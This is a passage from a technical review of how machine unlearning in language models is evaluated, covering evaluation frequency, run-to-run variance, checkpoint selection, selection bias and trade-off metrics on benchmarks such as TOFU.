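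The evidence for a recovery is weaker. It appeared in the BottomK runs, which trained on retained text throughout. Two methods in the original TOFU experiments also regained general performance, but their forgetting weakened at the same time. Yang's method trains on no retained text, and its scores on the other fictitious authors do not recover substantially once they start to fall, apart from the doubtful Phi rebound. Stabilisation may therefore depend on a retain term, but including one does not guarantee it. The sample answers from Ji and colleagues only got worse between epochs 1 and 10, despite the penalty on retained documents.

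Not every run collapses. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* saved a checkpoint after each fifth of training and deliberately trained for slightly longer than recommended. With NPO plus a penalty for changing retained predictions, much of the knowledge was recoverable at first, but the model later gave many nonsensical answers, with a partial compromise in between. RMU was less prone to collapse, but further training did little to make the knowledge harder to recover. A run may also end without collapsing simply because it stopped early, as Yang's ten flat epochs with the Phi model show.

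Even when the stages occur, their timing depends on the learning rate, so the epoch number alone does not identify them. After two epochs on the 10% split at the lower learning rate, Yang's Llama model still gave the answers it was meant to forget a probability of 0.88, while at the higher rate it had already collapsed.

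## How often to evaluate

Evaluations only sample the trajectory, so they can miss any change that begins and ends between two of them. How much this matters depends on how long the model stays usable, which nobody knows before the run.

### Steps and epochs

At a batch size of 16, an epoch over the 400 question-answer pairs in TOFU's 10% split takes 25 steps, so five epochs take 125. Evaluating at the end of each epoch measures the model after five of those steps.

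The 1% split has 40 pairs, which fill two batches and half of a third. An epoch takes three steps if the training program keeps the half-full batch and two if it doesn't. Evaluating once per epoch therefore means evaluating every two or three steps on the 1% split and every 25 steps on the 10% split. Even if both models changed at the same rate per step, the curve for the 1% split would look smoother.

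Steps are a better unit, although some change the weights more than others. *Learning What to Forget* (2026), which trains for ten epochs on TOFU, raises the learning rate during the first epoch and lowers it for the rest of the run, so a step near the start or end changes the weights less than a step at the peak. An evaluation interval is easiest to interpret when researchers also report the batch size and learning-rate schedule.

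### A usable window between two evaluations

In this invented example, a run on the 10% split lasts 125 steps, and the model is usable only from step 53 to step 69. Before step 53 it still answers the forget questions, and after step 69 it has lost too much retained knowledge. An evaluator who tests only at the end of each epoch (steps 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125) finds no forgetting at step 50 and a collapsed model at step 75. The evaluator misses all 17 usable models and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the method never forgets selectively.

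If the window contains $w$ consecutive steps and the evaluations are $k$ steps apart, at least one must land in the window whenever $k \le w$. With a longer interval and a randomly chosen first evaluation, the chance is $w/k$, so in general

$$P(\text{window found}) = \min\left(1, \frac{w}{k}\right).$$

Evaluating at least every 17 steps guarantees an evaluation inside this window. With an interval of 25 steps, the chance is 68%, because 17 of the 25 possible starting points lead to one.

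| Interval in steps | Evaluations in 125 steps | Chance of finding the window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 100% |
| 10 | 12 or 13 | 100% |
| 17 | 7 or 8 | 100% |
| 25 | 5 | 68% |
| 50 | 2 or 3 | 34% |
| 125 | 1 | 14% |

Epochs end on the same steps in every run, so repeating the run with new random seeds would miss the window again if it stayed in the same place. Staggering the evaluations across runs would help without adding any more of them. For example, three runs could each be evaluated every 25 steps, starting at steps 8, 16 and 25. Together, their evaluations would be at most nine steps apart. This works only if the window barely moves between runs.

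A single evaluation inside the window shows that usable models exist, but not which one is best. To guarantee $m$ evaluations inside the window, the interval must be at most $w/m$. Guaranteeing three evaluations in this window requires an interval of at most five steps.

A short pilot run with frequent evaluations can help when $w$ is unknown, because it gives an estimate of the fastest change per step, $s$. Take a combined score that is high only when the model has forgotten the target and kept the rest. If this score is $A$ at one evaluation and $B$ at the next, its highest value in between is at most

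$$\frac{A + B + sk}{2}.$$

Suppose a model's score is 0.10 at step 50 and 0.05 at step 75, and can change by up to 0.05 per step. Between those evaluations, the score could rise as high as 0.70. If the same two scores came from evaluations five steps apart, it could rise no higher than 0.20.

An estimate from one learning rate may not hold at another. In Yang's results on the 10% split, the decline came several epochs sooner at the higher rate.

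### What the usual intervals can show

*Learning What to Forget* reports final checkpoints and expresses its main scores relative to the original model, which gives two points per run, the start and the end. At the paper's batch size of 32, ten epochs on the 10% split would take about 125 steps, so an evaluator checking the invented run at that point would see only the collapsed model.

A final score also depends on when the run ends. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) extended the training of its best methods from five epochs to ten. For most of them, forget accuracy fell further and retain performance dropped slightly, while general ability barely changed. The paper's own method, JensUn, had the best trade-off at both lengths.

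Training separate runs of different lengths can give different results from evaluating one run at the same numbers of steps when the learning rate schedule depends on the run's length. With a schedule like the one in *Learning What to Forget*, a five-epoch run ends with a learning rate near zero, whereas a ten-epoch run is still at more than half its peak rate after five epochs.

*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) evaluates every five epochs from 5 to 50 and keeps the earliest model with both forget scores at zero. The selected model may have trained for almost five epochs longer than it needed to. The learning rate rises during these runs, so the model probably changes more between later evaluations than between earlier ones.

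Evaluating at the end of each epoch can be enough to establish the order of slow changes. *ShadowBench* tracked models as they unlearned facts about Elon Musk. By the end of the first epoch, their ROUGE scores on direct questions had already dropped sharply, but they still named Musk in their written reasoning almost every time they worked through indirect questions. Under gradient difference with a penalty for changing predictions on retained data, the model stopped naming him only at epoch 3, when it collapsed.

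The curves clearly show that the model lost direct recall first, but not when in the first epoch this happened. They also do not show whether, shortly before the evaluation at epoch 3, the model still worked but had stopped naming Musk.

Some researchers evaluate several times within an epoch. Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, evaluated at four evenly spaced points in a single epoch. This is enough to catch any state that lasts at least a quarter of an epoch, but with a large forget set, a quarter of an epoch can be hundreds of steps. Zhang and colleagues could place gradient ascent's peak at the sixth step only because they evaluated after every update.

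### Overshoot in a run measured at every step

Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning*, measured an image classifier at each of 120 unlearning steps. The classifier sorted small photographs into ten categories, and the forget set was the 10% of training images with the greatest estimated influence on the classifier. They turned off early stopping to see the effects of unlearning for too long.

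They compared adaptive gradient unlearning (AGU) with their own method, SRAGU. AGU changes each weight in proportion to how strongly it responds to the forget set. SRAGU does the same but makes smaller changes in layers whose weights look unstable by a statistical test. The table shows the KL divergence from a retrained reference on the forget set, averaged over five seeds. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they are identical.

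| Step | AGU | SRAGU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| 20 | 0.231 | 0.218 |
| 40 | 0.189 | 0.182 |
| 60 | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| 80 | 0.178 | 0.159 |
| 100 | 0.191 | 0.156 |
| 120 | 0.198 | 0.158 |

AGU approached the reference until about step 60, then moved away and lost more than a quarter of its progress. The final scores alone would show a modest improvement and a clear advantage for SRAGU, 0.158 to 0.198. But the two methods were almost level at step 60, so most of SRAGU's advantage comes from the second half of the run, after AGU should have stopped.

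The researchers also defined a measure of overshoot. Let $\epsilon(t)$ be the largest difference between the two models' predictions on any forget example, and let $t^*$ be the first step at which it falls to a target of 0.22. Then

$$\text{overshoot} = \max_{t \ge t^*} \epsilon(t) - 0.22.$$

Overshoot was 0.047 for AGU and 0.019 for SRAGU. It is a maximum over the evaluated points, so evaluating fewer of them can only lower it or leave it unchanged. An overshoot measured every 20 steps is therefore not comparable with one measured at every step.

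These results need caution because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. AGU's prediction difference reportedly reaches its minimum near step 60, yet the average step at which it first meets the target is 92. Retained accuracy is about 92% in the trajectory data but about 65% in other tables for what appears to be the same setting. The rise in AGU's divergence after step 60 is only about twice its standard error, assuming the measurements at the two steps are independent. The study illustrates well how evaluating only at the end can miss a reversal, but it is weak evidence of how large or common such reversals are, particularly in language models.

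### Variation between runs

A bend in a single curve may come from the unlearning method or from chance. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* reports that gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, was enough to change the whole trajectory in runs on Phi-1.5 and Llama-3.2-3B.

The likely cause is tiny rounding differences, which this paper's unlearning method may amplify. The model writes several answers to each forget question and then trains on the one least like its original answer. A tiny change in a probability can lead it to write a different answer, which then affects all later training. Methods that train on fixed text may be less sensitive because their training text can't change in this way. The comparison used single runs, so it does not show how much two runs without checkpointing would differ.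 The researchers advise avoiding techniques like checkpointing or testing their effect, although they saw the same general trends across models.

Yu and colleagues give a reason to expect small differences to grow. In their simplified linear model, two copies undergo gradient ascent on the same $n$ forget examples, whose inputs form the matrix $X$. If their weights initially differ by $\Delta_0$, then after $t$ steps they differ by

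$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{n} X^\top X\right)^t \Delta_0,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $I$ is the identity matrix. The researchers used this formula for copies that had learned their data in different orders, but it holds whatever caused the initial difference. The difference stays constant in directions that the forget examples do not involve and grows exponentially in the others. At 10% per step, it would be 117 times as large after 50 steps and about 150,000 times as large after 125. Language models are not linear and researchers usually clip large gradients, so these figures are not forecasts. They do suggest that runs will differ more towards the end, where a final evaluation takes place.

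Differences in speed also make evaluations at a fixed epoch misleading. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with four datasets in different orders, the dataset to be forgotten had taught the models to refuse requests. After one epoch of gradient ascent on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of the refusals had fallen by 7.9, 5.3 or 6.3 when that dataset came first, second or third in training, but by only 0.2 when it came last. An epoch-end evaluation thus compared models at very different stages of forgetting. (This does not contradict Chew and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned facts go faster than pretrained ones, since all four datasets here were part of fine-tuning.)

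Averaging over runs can make sudden changes look gradual. If the retain score in each of five runs drops from 0.9 to 0 in a single step, at steps 50, 58, 66, 74 and 82, the average declines over more than 30 steps. At step 66, the average is 0.36, but three of the models have collapsed and two are undamaged. Plotting the individual runs avoids this problem.

### How many runs and how many questions

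Repeated runs can vary in two ways. Researchers can unlearn the same trained model several times, or they can train several models and unlearn each one. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, found that many studies do only the former, typically with three to ten repeats. If there are $I$ trained models and $J$ unlearning runs for each, the variance of the average score is

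$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2}{J}\right),$$

where $\sigma_{\text{train}}^2$ is the variance due to the trained model and $\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2$ the variance due to the unlearning run. More unlearning runs shrink only the second term in the brackets.

The researchers estimated both variances for image classifiers, using 75 trained models with ten unlearning runs each. For the forget accuracy of a method called UNSIR, the variance averaged 38.6 squared percentage points between trained models and 22.9 between unlearning runs on the same model. With one trained model and ten unlearning runs, the average score would have a standard error of 6.4 points, and more runs on that model could not bring it below 6.2. Using ten trained models with one run each would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points.

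Halving the width of a confidence interval requires four times as many runs. Estimating UNSIR's forget accuracy with a 95% confidence interval two points wide would take an average of 184 trained models with three unlearning runs each, and an interval one point wide would take 736. Estimating its retain accuracy would take only one trained model for either width. The figures varied greatly between methods and between the image classes to be forgotten, so a fixed rule such as "five seeds" can require more runs than necessary in one case and far too few in another.

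Lanyon and colleagues report that the problem extends to language models. Repeating the training stage is practical for TOFU, where fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model took about ten minutes, but for WMDP or RWKU it would mean repeating pretraining. Repeated unlearning runs are enough for a developer who only wants to know how a method works on one existing model, but a general claim about the method requires several trained models.

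The number of questions is a separate source of uncertainty. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p = 0.5$, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points for 40 questions, 10 for 100, 5 for 400 and 1.6 for WMDP's 3,668.

This formula fails near 0 and 1, where scores often fall after successful forgetting. It gives a margin of zero for a model that gets none of 40 questions right. Lanyon and colleagues suggest the Wilson interval for such cases. With no correct answers, its upper limit is $z^2/(n + z^2)$, where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. This gives 8.8% for 40 questions and 1.0% for 400, so a model that scores zero on the 1% split could still know roughly one fact in eleven.

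Changes between checkpoints are easier to detect than these margins suggest, as long as both models answer the same questions. Suppose the retain score on 400 questions falls from 60% to 55%. If the two scores came from independent samples, the drop would be only 1.4 standard errors. But if the questions were the same, and 25 answers went from right to wrong and only 5 from wrong to right, McNemar's test, which counts only the answers that changed, gives $(25 - 5)/\sqrt{25 + 5} = 3.7$ standard errors. Drawing new questions at each checkpoint would lose this advantage and add noise to the curve.

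*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) applies McNemar's test in this way. It used only one training seed, and it notes that resampling the questions does not measure variation between seeds. Another training run may therefore fail to reproduce a score that has a narrow confidence interval over questions.

### Reducing the cost

Frequent evaluation is slow mainly because the model has to generate many answers. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that ROUGE evaluation took about 9 of the 12 hours in each experiment. For TOFU's 10% split, a full evaluation requires 400 forget answers and 617 retain answers. Evaluating every five steps for 125 steps would require 25,425 answers.

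Using a small fixed set of questions, or probe set, reduces this computation. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses 40 random questions from each of its sets for this reason, and *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* uses a fixed random sample of 400 retain questions. These examples show that probe sets are practical, but they don't establish that probe sets find the same turning points as full sets. With 40 questions, an evaluator should easily notice a forget score falling from 0.95 to 0.40, but might miss a retain score falling from 0.90 to 0.85.

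Some signals are available at every step without having the model generate answers. Training already computes the loss and the gradient, and methods with a retain term also compute the loss on a batch of retained text. The gradient changed sharply at the stage boundaries in the BottomK runs, but those runs did not test whether such a change can trigger an evaluation in time.

*Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) reports a more direct test of a warning signal. Its method adds a penalty when forgetting exceeds an estimate of what retraining would cause. The researchers derive the estimate from proxy data obtained through prompting, without retraining a model. With 1% of the data to forget, the penalty stayed at zero and the model showed no sign of excessive forgetting. With 5%, the retain loss under ordinary gradient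 difference jumped near step 18, and the penalty rose at about the same step.

The two rose together, so the penalty gave little or no advance notice, although the paper calls this an early warning. They also came from different runs, one with the penalty active and one without it. The result supports using the penalty to limit damage during training more than using it to monitor other methods.

A signal that takes little compute to measure can also fail to show when a model starts to move away from the retrained reference. This happened with AGU in Partohaghighi and colleagues' experiment, where the model's distance from its original weights grew smoothly from 0.026 at step 40 to 0.032 at step 60 and 0.036 at step 80.

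The method in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* computes a more useful signal during training, a reward that rises as the model's answers to the forget questions become less like the original ones. In one Llama run, the reward reached its maximum within 50 steps, or two epochs, so evaluating at the end of each epoch would have given only two points during the change. With Phi-1.5 and ten sampled answers per question, the corresponding change did not come until the eighth epoch. Retained performance dropped in the epoch when the answers changed and recovered soon afterwards. A fixed schedule with frequent evaluations only at the start would have caught the change in Llama but missed it in Phi.

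An evaluator could combine these signals by recording the loss and gradient at every step, running a probe of 40 forget and 40 retain questions every five steps, and reserving the full evaluation for places where one of them changes sharply. In the invented run, the probes at steps 55, 60 and 65 would fall inside the window. Full evaluations at those three steps, the start and the end would bring the total to 7,085 answers, or 28% of the number needed for a full evaluation every five steps. Each part of this plan is in use, but the combination, though reasonable, still needs testing against dense evaluation.

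Saving weights more often than evaluating them is another sensible precaution. An evaluator who finds no forgetting at step 50 and collapse at step 75 can then go back and test step 60 or 65. For a model with eight billion weights stored at two bytes each, a checkpoint takes 16 gigabytes, and saving one every five steps for 125 steps takes 400 gigabytes. With LoRA, only the small correction to the weights needs saving, so keeping every step may be practical.

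## Choosing a checkpoint and comparing whole runs

A developer who evaluates frequently has many candidate models but can deploy only one. Researchers comparing two methods must pick a checkpoint for each, and their choices can determine which method looks better.

### Rules for picking one checkpoint

The three-stage account of a run suggests stopping during stabilisation, when the forget score is low and the model has regained some of what it should keep. To find this stage without test questions, an evaluator would look for the sharp change in the gradient that ends the unlearning stage, train until the next one, and go back to a checkpoint saved between the two. But only the BottomK runs had clear boundaries between stages, and a run may not recover at all. Training curves also don't show how close the forget score is to the retrained reference's, so they are better for deciding where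 to evaluate than for choosing the final checkpoint.

Other researchers stop unlearning when the forget score crosses a threshold. Shamsian and colleagues aim for the original model's score on test data it never saw, since a model that had not trained on the forget examples should do about as well on them as on other unseen examples. This requires a comparable test set but no retrained model. The reasoning fails when the forget set is a whole category. An image classifier that had never learned the label "cat" would never give it, so the right target score for cat photographs would be zero.

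Thresholds can also stop a run too late or too early. The speech-recognition runs went far past their threshold because the score jumped between evaluations. Noise can stop a run too early. With 40 questions and a score near 0.4, the standard error is about 0.08, so one low reading may come well before the true score reaches the threshold. Waiting for two low readings in a row reduces that risk but makes overshoot more likely. A collapsed model will also meet a threshold that is set only on the forget score.

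*ShadowBench* adds a check for collapse and searches over learning rates as well as epochs. Each method had nine candidates per model, from three epochs at each of three learning rates. The researchers discarded candidates that still named the forgotten person, had degenerated into repeated punctuation, or had a perplexity above roughly 100 on general text. (Perplexity is $e^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the average loss per token, so it is 1 for a model that assigns probability 1 to every correct token.) From the rest, they kept the candidate with the highest perplexity on the forget answers. Applying this rule requires forget questions, general text and someone to read the output.

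The rule sets no limit on the loss of neighbour knowledge. When Llama-3-8B unlearned facts about Elon Musk by gradient ascent, its perplexity on the forget answers was 6.2 after one epoch and 48 billion after two. Its perplexity on the retain answers rose from 4.7 to 3.1 million, but the rule selected the second epoch because perplexity on general text rose only from 5.9 to 58. A much better model may have existed between the two epochs, but the researchers saved no checkpoints there.

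The final step also favours the most heavily altered model that passes the checks, whereas a retrained reference would have only moderate perplexity on the forget answers. In four of the six cases, the researchers did not choose the model their numerical criteria favoured. The table gives perplexity on forget answers, then on general text.

| Model and method | Chosen checkpoint | Checkpoint favoured by the numbers |
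|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient difference | 70 / 12 | 4,472 / 14 |
| Qwen, NPO | 2,531 / 34 | 10,475 / 45 |
| Llama, gradient difference | $2 \times 10^9$ / 27 | $3 \times 10^{22}$ / 64 |
| Llama, NPO | 6,730 / 82 | 9,512 / 77 |

The researchers may have made the first three choices by reading the models' output, since the rejected models came from later epochs. They describe the rejected Qwen gradient-difference model as collapsed, although its perplexity on general text was only 14. A perplexity limit of 100 therefore misses some collapses. The last choice is harder to explain, because the rejected model came from an earlier epoch and was better on both numbers.

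Yao (2026), in *H2DF*, sets a target for each forget example instead of one for the average. Before unlearning, Yao measures the original model's loss on texts it never trained on, grouped by features such as length. In the experiments on MUSE's news articles, a passage's lower target $a$ is the median loss of its matching group, and its upper target is the loss that 90% of the group stays below. Training raises the passage's loss $\ell$ with a weight of

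$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - \ell)/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.25.$$

The weight is 0.98 when the loss is 1 nat below the target, 0.5 at the target and 0.12 half a nat above it. A second term lowers the loss if it rises above the upper target.

Yao chooses the checkpoint where the share of 200 validation passages still below their lower targets is closest to half. Yao calls this a heuristic, but half is a natural choice because the lower target is a median, so about half of a set of unseen passages would fall below it. Another 40% would fall between the two targets and 10% above both.

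| Passages | Below | Between | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected for unseen text | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Step 40 | 57.5% | 12.5% | 30% |
| Step 50 | 28% | 16% | 56% |

The rule selects step 40. It requires matched unseen texts, but no retrained model and no retain set, and three weaknesses follow from its design:

- **It matches only one point of the distribution.** At step 40, three times as many passages were above the upper target as one would expect for unseen text.
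- **It ignores damage elsewhere.** On the full test data, the retain loss rose from 0.76 to 1.67, slightly above the forget loss of 1.56. The targets came from the original model, and by step 40 other text had become less familiar too. That is probably why a membership inference attack still had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.98 before unlearning.
- **It always returns a checkpoint.** With another random seed, the closest one was step 50, where 93% of passages were still below target. A limit on the permitted distance from half would have exposed this run as a failure.

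### Selection bias

The highest of many measured scores is usually above that checkpoint's true score, because choosing the maximum favours checkpoints whose scores were raised by measurement error. Suppose that several checkpoints are equally good and that their measured scores have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the highest score exceeds the true value by about $1.2\sigma$ for 5 checkpoints, $2.0\sigma$ for 25 and $2.6\sigma$ for 125. With 100 questions and a true score of 50%, $\sigma$ is 5 percentage points, so the highest score would on average be about 6, 10 or 13 points too high.

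More frequent evaluation therefore makes the inflation worse, although these figures overstate it for a single run because neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and are tested on the same questions, so their errors are not independent. Trying more learning rates and seeds adds candidates that differ more from one another. A comparison is also biased if one method's score is the best of 200 candidates and the other's comes from a single final checkpoint.

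The evaluator can remove the inflation by picking the checkpoint with one set of questions and reporting its score on another. Errors in the second set have no influence on the choice, so the reported score is a fair estimate for the chosen model, however many checkpoints the evaluator compares. A small first set can still lead to a poor choice. For TOFU, it would be sensible to split the questions by author, because questions about the same author overlap.

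Yao fixed the selection rule before running the full evaluation and used the 200 validation passages only to choose a checkpoint. *ShadowBench* reports as results the same perplexities it used to make its choice. Its main finding is less affected by this bias because it concerns indirect questions that were not used in the selection. *Distribution Preference Optimization* reports each method at the epoch with the best forget quality, which is also one of the measures it compares. Choosing by forget quality is risky even without noise, since one of Yang's models passed the forget-quality test while it was collapsing.

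### A ranking that reverses

In this invented example, method A forgets quickly and method B slowly. Each cell gives the forget score, then the retain score.

| Step | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.60 / 0.86 | 0.80 / 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.35 / 0.80 | 0.55 / 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.20 / 0.60 | 0.34 / 0.84 |
| 40 | 0.05 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.75 |

The retain score minus the forget score gives a simple overall measure. On this measure, A leads 0.45 to 0.32 at step 20, but B leads 0.55 to 0.15 at step 40. A study's recommendation would therefore depend on whether both runs were stopped at step 20 or step 40.

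A fairer comparison pools all the checkpoints and discards any that another one beats. One checkpoint beats another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The checkpoints that remain form the Pareto front. B's model at step 20 beats A's at step 10, B's at step 30 beats A's at step 20, and B's at step 40 beats A's at step 30. B therefore offers the better trade-off over most of the range but takes longer to reach it.

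A's model at step 40 also stays on the front, because no other model has such a low forget score. It has lost most of the knowledge it was meant to keep, so choosing a model from the front requires a minimum retain score. Noise in a single measurement can also put a checkpoint on the front.

### Comparison at equal retention

Fixing one score and comparing the other gives a single ranking. At a retain score of 0.80, A has a forget score of 0.35. B's retain score crosses 0.80 between steps 30 and 40, and linear interpolation between those checkpoints gives a forget score of about 0.28.

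Real checkpoints rarely land on exactly the same retain score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, adjust the models after training instead. They mix the original weights $\theta_0$ with the unlearned weights $\theta_T$:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_T, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

They look for the largest $\alpha$ at which the mixture keeps a set share of the original extraction strength on retained answers, then compare extraction strength on the forget answers. They prefer mixing to retuning each method because small changes in training settings can change the result greatly, and each new setting requires another run. Both scores changed fairly smoothly with $\alpha$.

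The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU. Each cell gives extraction strength on retained answers, then on forget answers.

| Method | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.75 / 0.13 | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.49 |
| Gradient difference | 0.75 / 0.03 | 0.74 / 0.34 | 0.78 / 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty for changed predictions | 0.73 / 0.05 | 0.72 / 0.10 | 0.78 / 0.28 |
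| NPO | 0.74 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.71 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.75 |

The two methods that add a retain term to gradient ascent did best, so Wang, Han and colleagues argue that other researchers dismissed such methods too early. Before the adjustment, plain gradient ascent had erased both the targeted knowledge and the knowledge the model was meant to keep, while NPO had removed too little of the targeted knowledge.

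The adjustment did not make retention equal, though. On the 10% split, gradient ascent had lost 15% of the original retained score and RMU only 5%, which allowed gradient ascent to forget more.

Mixing also does not remove the need to choose a checkpoint, since a different endpoint gives different mixtures. On the 5% split, stopping the prediction-penalty run earlier lowered the adjusted forget score from 0.10 to 0.02 and raised the retained score from 0.72 to 0.79. On the 1% split, earlier stopping raised both scores, so it was not clearly better. The researchers reported early stopping after tuning, so some of the benefit may be selection bias.

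Methods can also be compared the other way, at a fixed forget score. Shamsian and colleagues bring every method to the same forget threshold and rank the methods on test performance alone. This suits a developer who must meet a set standard of forgetting. If the developer can instead tolerate only a set loss of ability, comparing methods at equal retention is more suitable.

### The area under the forget-retain curve

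Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, summarise the whole trade-off in one number. They divide the forget and retain scores by their starting values $F_0$ and $R_0$, plot one against the other, and compute the area under the curve:

$$\text{Norm-AUC} = \int_0^1 \frac{R}{R_0}\; d\!\left(\frac{F}{F_0}\right).$$

If both scores fall at the same relative rate, the curve is a diagonal line and the area is 0.5. If the model loses the whole forget set before it loses anything else, the area is 1. An area below 0.5 means the model tends to lose the knowledge it should keep faster than it loses the forget set.

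The 2026 version of the paper reports values from 0.45 to 0.73. For gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, with facts about invented people that the model had learned in a single wording, the value was 0.62, which indicates modest selectivity. If the curve had the form $R/R_0 = (F/F_0)^k$ and an area of 0.62, the model would have lost 35% of its retained score when it had lost half of its forget score.

Dividing by the starting scores makes it possible to compare models whose scores differed before unlearning, but it hides how low those scores were. On reworded TOFU questions, the average probability of the correct answer was only 0.12 before unlearning, so small absolute changes became large relative ones. The 2025 version therefore also reports an area based on unscaled scores, with every curve extended to start at the point where both scores are 1.

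An area also counts parts of the run that nobody would use. Wu and colleagues also report the retain score when the forget score has fallen to a fixed low level. The two measures usually agree, but they differed for gradient ascent on the facts about invented people. Models trained on three wordings of each fact had a slightly higher area than those trained on one (0.63 versus 0.62) but a slightly lower retain score at a forget score of 0.1 (0.15 versus 0.16). These differences are too small to rank the models by either measure.

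When runs stop at different forget scores, their ranking by area can also depend on how the missing part of a curve is treated. In the invented example, A's area is 0.80, and B's curve ends at a forget score of 0.20. B's area is 0.75 if the missing part counts as zero and 0.84 if a straight line joins its last point to the origin. Over the range that both runs cover, B's area is 0.75 and A's is 0.73.

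### Curves over time and curves over settings

Wu and colleagues trace the curve for gradient ascent by evaluating a run every five steps from 0 to 75. Their other main method, the task vector, has no such sequence. They first train a copy of the model to memorise the forget set, giving weights $\theta_{\text{overfit}}$, and then move the original weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta = \theta_0 - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}} - \theta_0).$$

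Each value of $\alpha$ gives one point, and the points for 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 form a curve that looks like the one for gradient ascent. But the models on this curve are not successive checkpoints from a training run, so it has no steps, stages or evaluation interval.

A curve over time shows what a developer would get by stopping a run earlier or later. A curve over a setting, such as the learning rate, the weight of the retain term or $\alpha$, shows what would happen if the developer built the model differently. A developer can use either to compare trade-offs, but only the curve over time can show when a model forgot something or whether it later recovered that knowledge. If Yang trained a separate model for each number of epochs, a curve with epochs on its axis would also be a curve over a setting.

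Spacing affects both kinds of curve. A model could go from mild forgetting to collapse between $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 5$ with no point in between, just as it could between two epochs, but adding a value of $\alpha$ requires no further training. The area under a curve over time is harder to define, because a model that recovers during stabilisation can have two retain scores at the same forget score. The evaluator must then decide which to count, for example by using only the Pareto front.

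### Changing course at a checkpoint

A trajectory can also guide the rest of a run. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) study unlearning that can update only a small group of weights, and they use a checkpoint late in the run to reconsider which weights to update.

At the start, they estimate the effect that an unlearning update to each candidate group of weights would have. The score is the predicted forgetting minus the predicted damage to behaviour worth keeping, divided by the amount of unspecific change. The highest-scoring groups become editable. In one set of 200-step experiments, the procedure then continued as follows:

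1. Train to step 160 and save everything needed to resume exactly, including the optimiser's state and the order of the batches.
2. From that checkpoint, train for 20 steps with the same editable weights, and separately for 20 steps after exchanging 1% of them for the best groups left out.
3. If the exchange does not help by more than a preset margin, finish the run with the original selection.
4. Otherwise, try exchanges of 0%, 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10%, train each version to step 200, and keep the best.

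The researchers also tested the procedure on LACUNA, a benchmark that includes personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses. With gradient difference, the procedure did better than a fixed selection in 6 of 12 runs and tied in the other 6. It required 1.45 times as much training on average, compared with 16 times for trying every exchange at five points in the run.

The method cannot lose to the unchanged selection, because that selection is always one of the options and Qian and colleagues choose between the options using the same final score that they report. The absence of losses is therefore not evidence that the method is safe. Selection bias may also inflate the wins, and a test on separate questions might show some losses.

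The gains were also small. The average improvement was 0.165 and the median was 0.0025, on a scale where final scores averaged about 107 for three of the four types of personal detail. In the same experiment, a competing method that chose its editable weights only once scored 7.1 points higher on average. The initial choice of weights therefore mattered far more than revising it at step 160, when only a fifth of the run remained.

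## Which retained knowledge is lost

An unlearning update changes weights that the model also uses for other knowledge. The resulting losses tend to be concentrated in neighbour knowledge, the retained facts that resemble the forget set in subject, answer, wording or internal representation.

### How an update affects another example

For a small weight change $\Delta w$, the loss on a retained example $q$ changes by about $g_q \cdot \Delta w$, where $g_q$ is the gradient of that loss. Gradient ascent on a forget example $f$ changes the weights by $\Delta w = \eta g_f$, so the retained example's loss rises by about $\eta\, g_q \cdot g_f$. This is the first-order approximation behind the G-effect, applied to single examples.

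As Chen and colleagues point out, an ordinary training step on the retained example $q$ also changes the loss on the forgotten example $f$, by about $-\eta\, g_f \cdot g_q$. If the two gradients align, this step restores some of the model's knowledge of $f$.

The final layer shows what makes two gradients align. For a single predicted token, with activations $a$ entering the layer and prediction error $p - e_y$ as before, the dot product of the two gradients for this layer is

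$$(a_q \cdot a_f)\,\big((p_q - e_{y_q}) \cdot (p_f - e_{y_f})\big).$$

The factor $a_q \cdot a_f$ is large when the model represents the two contexts similarly. The other factor compares the prediction errors and is never negative when both examples have the same correct token. A retained fact can therefore be vulnerable because its question resembles a forget question, because the two questions have the same answer, or for both reasons. Earlier layers follow the same pattern, with their own inputs and error signals.

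### An exact result for linear regression

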